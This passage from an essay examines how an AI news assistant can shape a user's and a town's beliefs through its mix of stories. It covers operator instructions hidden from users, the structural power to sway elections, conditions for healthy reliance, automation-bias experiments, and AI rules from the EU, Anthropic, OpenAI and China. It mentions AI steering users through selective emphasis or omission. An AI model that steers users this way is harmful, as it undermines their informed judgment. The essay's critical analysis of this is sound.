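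The company behind Ana's assistant could change her news without telling her, and companies behind many real products could do the same. Anthropic lets *operators*, the businesses that build products on Claude, change many of its default behaviours, and it tells Claude to assume that users may not be able to see an operator's instructions. For example, operators can switch off Claude's default of giving balanced perspectives on controversial topics. Anthropic's example of a good reason to do this is an app for practising debates.

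Another of Anthropic's examples is an airline that tells Claude not to discuss the current weather. Claude should generally follow the instruction, because the airline probably has a legitimate reason, and should tell customers who ask that it can't discuss the weather. This works well for those customers, but if a news app told its assistant to leave out bus services, Ana would find out only if she asked about them. Claude might refuse such an instruction, since Anthropic wants it to give operators less benefit of the doubt when an instruction could do more harm. Anthropic also wants Claude never to deny having confidential instructions. Anthropic itself sets these limits on operators.

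The comparison with slavery is extreme. Ana can stop using the assistant whenever she likes, and a newspaper's owner could replace its editor overnight too. It is also debatable whether changing a news summary interferes with anyone's choices. Pettit's objection therefore seems stronger the harder it is for Ana to leave, or to find out that anything has changed.

Political philosophers who write about automated influence also distinguish *interactional* objections, which concern what someone does to a particular person, from *structural* ones, which concern how a whole arrangement distributes things like power and knowledge. Suppose that 20,000 voters in Ana's town use the same assistant. A change in its mix of stories moves 2% of them from the candidate who would restore the buses to the one who promises more police patrols. That is 400 people, and because each of them takes a vote from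 one side and gives it to the other, the margin changes by 800 votes. (These numbers are illustrative.)

Most of the 20,000 have little to complain about individually, since 98% of them vote as they would have anyway. But whoever controls the mix could decide a close election, and the town has reason to object to that power even before anyone uses it.

Ana can't solve this problem by giving up the assistant, because the candidates will still campaign on crime if the other 19,999 people keep using it. The others' consent doesn't solve it either, because each of them has agreed only to get their own news this way, not to the combined effect on the election. The town would have to decide together what it wanted, and nobody has an individual right to a particular mix of stories. Some remedies could make matters worse. A regulator responsible for making sure everyone reads the news that is good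 for them would have more power over the town's beliefs than a careless company does.

A town with only one newspaper has a similar problem, but its residents all see the same front page and can argue about it. Koralus points out that personalised influence removes this shared experience, so people find it harder to notice what is happening and object together. Coeckelbergh describes the result as a form of inequality, because some people and organisations have much more power than others to shape their own and other people's beliefs.

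### Who exerts the influence

The moon influences the tides without trying to. Ana's assistant influences her in this broad sense, because its answers are part of the reason she ranks crime first. Coeckelbergh cites Freiman's view that a technology can be the source of a belief without having anything like human agency.

People often use "exerting influence" in a more demanding sense, to mean doing something to someone that one could be asked to justify. Swanepoel, whom Coeckelbergh also cites, links agency to intentional action. If she is right and the assistant has no intentions, it can't exert influence in this sense.

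The company can influence Ana's picture of the town, but whether it does depends on what it knows and decides. In the original example, it hasn't noticed the mix of stories, so it has power over her picture of the town without exercising it. It would exercise that power if it added crime stories to frighten people or removed them to reassure people. The hardest case is a company that discovers the effect and leaves the mix unchanged. I would say it exerts influence, since it could stop and has decided not to, though others might say it merely allows the influence to continue. Either way, the company now has to justify leaving the mix as it is.

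In the original story, then, nobody exerts influence in the demanding sense. Some writers on nudging would resist this answer. Cass Sunstein, a prominent defender of nudges, uses "choice architecture" for any surroundings that affect a decision, including steep hills and full moons. Koralus replies that many old cities have street layouts that nobody planned, and that little is gained by calling them urban planning. Ana's mix of stories is like one of those layouts, since it came from the separate decisions of many local websites. But a council that could move a street and never has still has some power over where people walk. Similarly, the company can have power over Ana even though nobody is exerting influence on her.

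Ana's own part in forming the belief doesn't change this. She asked the questions and drew the conclusion, but she drew it from what the assistant gave her. People who choose to read a novel and are changed by it don't usually deny that it affected them.

### When reliance seems acceptable

These objections suggest four conditions for acceptable reliance:

- the person trusts the source on a subject about as far as it is reliable on that subject;
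- she has real alternatives;
- she can afford to leave;
- she finds out about changes that affect what the source tells her.

The first condition is that the source does better on the subject than Ana would, because otherwise relying on it doesn't serve her. The condition applies to completeness as well as accuracy, so Ana meets it when she relies on the assistant for individual burglaries but not when she relies on its coverage of the town.

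Alternatives help only if they would tell her something different. A second assistant that used the same local websites would leave out the same council votes and repeat the same errors. Koralus wants a market in which AI systems compete on how well they suit their users, which might produce more variety. But if they competed for attention and crime stories held people's attention best, they might all end up offering much the same mix of news.

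Leaving can be hard even when the service is free. Ana, for instance, has become slow at reading the council minutes after a year away from them. People can also lose a system they wanted to keep. Bye and Kuhlmann describe the reaction when OpenAI retired its model GPT-4o in 2026, which affected an estimated 800,000 users. Many protested, and said they did so because the conversations had mattered to them, not because they were confused about what they had been talking to. Koralus therefore asks for continuity of service and for users to own and control their systems. But a user who can keep an old version indefinitely also keeps its faults. If Ana refused every update, she might never see the version that included council votes.

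Disclosure has to be specific to be useful. A message telling Ana that her assistant has started to include council minutes would help her understand why her news suddenly mentioned buses. Koralus thinks a general notice that an AI "may contain nudges in the public interest" would be as pointless as the cookie banners on European websites.

An arrangement could meet all four conditions and still face the structural objection. If 20,000 well-informed people happily used the same assistant, the company could still affect an election. But it would have less freedom to do so, because users would find out about the change and could switch to another assistant.

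### Testing whether trust follows reliability

Of the four conditions, the experiments described so far mainly bear on the first. One way to measure how well people meet it is to subtract how often they follow a source when it is wrong from how often they follow it when it is right. The larger the difference, the better their trust matches its reliability. Two of the earlier experiments included groups who found out the right answers, and the differences come out as follows:

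| Experiment | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues | −10 points | 46 points |
| Shaw and Nave | 8 points | 34 points |

These results look very good, but the two experiments tested different skills. Jones and colleagues' participants only had to learn which assistant to follow, while Shaw and Nave's had to judge a chatbot's answers one at a time, as users of real assistants must. The people who got feedback in Shaw and Nave's experiment also earned money for correct answers, so the feedback may not explain the whole result.

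Other safeguards were less effective. Showing people the AI's success rates made little difference in Kovach and colleagues' experiment, and Vicente and Matute's warnings only partly protected people. Finding out when a source has been wrong seems to work better than being told how often it is wrong. Giving people evidence without a recommendation avoided the bias in Benk and Miller's word puzzles but didn't clearly improve people's judgement.

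It would be harder to give Ana this kind of feedback, because nobody tells her the next day what yesterday's answer should have included. The closest equivalent might be a monthly comparison of how many crimes, council votes and other events were in the town's public records and how many of each appeared in her answers. If crimes made up a fifth of the events but half of her news, she would see the difference at once. Someone would still have to decide what counted as an event, and none of these experiments tested such a comparison.

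### Where the rules draw the line

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act bans selling or using an AI system that distorts people's behaviour through subliminal techniques, or through purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones. The ban applies only if the system appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The distortion can be the objective or just the effect, so a company could break this rule without wanting to change anyone's decision.

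Ana's assistant would still be unlikely to break it. Nothing about the mix of stories is purposefully manipulative or deceptive. The influence doesn't seem subliminal either, though someone might argue that it is because Ana isn't aware of it. She can read every word of the answers and is unaware only of what they leave out. Even if the mix changed her vote, it would be hard to show that this caused significant harm.

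Article 14 deals with reliance more directly. Systems that the Act classes as high-risk will have to be designed so that people can oversee them properly, which includes being able to remain aware of the risk of automation bias. This requirement applies even if no one has done anything manipulative. It would probably cover a polyp-detection aid, since many medical devices count as high-risk. It wouldn't cover Ana's assistant, because although the Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems intended to influence elections, her assistant isn't intended to do that, whatever effect it has.

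So the Act prohibits some manipulation and deception by AI systems in general, but it addresses excessive reliance only where the stakes are high, and mainly by making people aware of it. The experiments with warnings suggest that awareness will help somewhat but won't be enough.

AI companies' own rules cover more ordinary uses. Anthropic wants Claude not to encourage people to rely on it too much when this isn't in their interest. For instance, if someone says she wants to improve her own skills, Claude should take that into account. If she relies on it for emotional support, it should show that it cares about her having other support too. Anthropic also counts the loss of people's epistemic autonomy as a harm to society. But it acknowledges that Claude may not always behave as the rules describe, and it expects to revise them as its understanding improves. On Pettit's view, a promise that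 the company can rewrite does little to check its power, although publishing the promise lets outsiders notice when it changes.

OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as the company's formal framework for how its models should behave. The February 2025 version forbade the assistant to pursue its own agenda by steering users, including through selective emphasis or omission. This nearly covers Ana's case, but her assistant has no agenda. An October 2025 revision discouraged behaviour that could isolate users or make them emotionally reliant on the assistant.

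Governments have also focused on emotional reliance. According to Bye and Kuhlmann, China's 2026 rules on human-like AI services ban companies from engineering emotional dependence. They report that major platforms responded by removing companion features, which cut millions of users off from the relationships they had built. The rules therefore caused some people to lose a system they already depended on.

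Bye and Kuhlmann accept that companies can exploit people by simulating affection, but they object to rules that presume users don't understand what they are doing. They think such rules are hardest on people who relate to others in unusual ways, including many neurodivergent people. Their argument is about fairness, and they don't measure how much harm such rules cause or prevent. They also usefully distinguish warning people about a product from telling them how to interpret their own experience of it. A rule that made Ana's assistant disclose how it selects stories would warn her about the product. She would learn that it reports every crime and a quarter of everything else, and could decide for herself whether crime was still the town's main problem.
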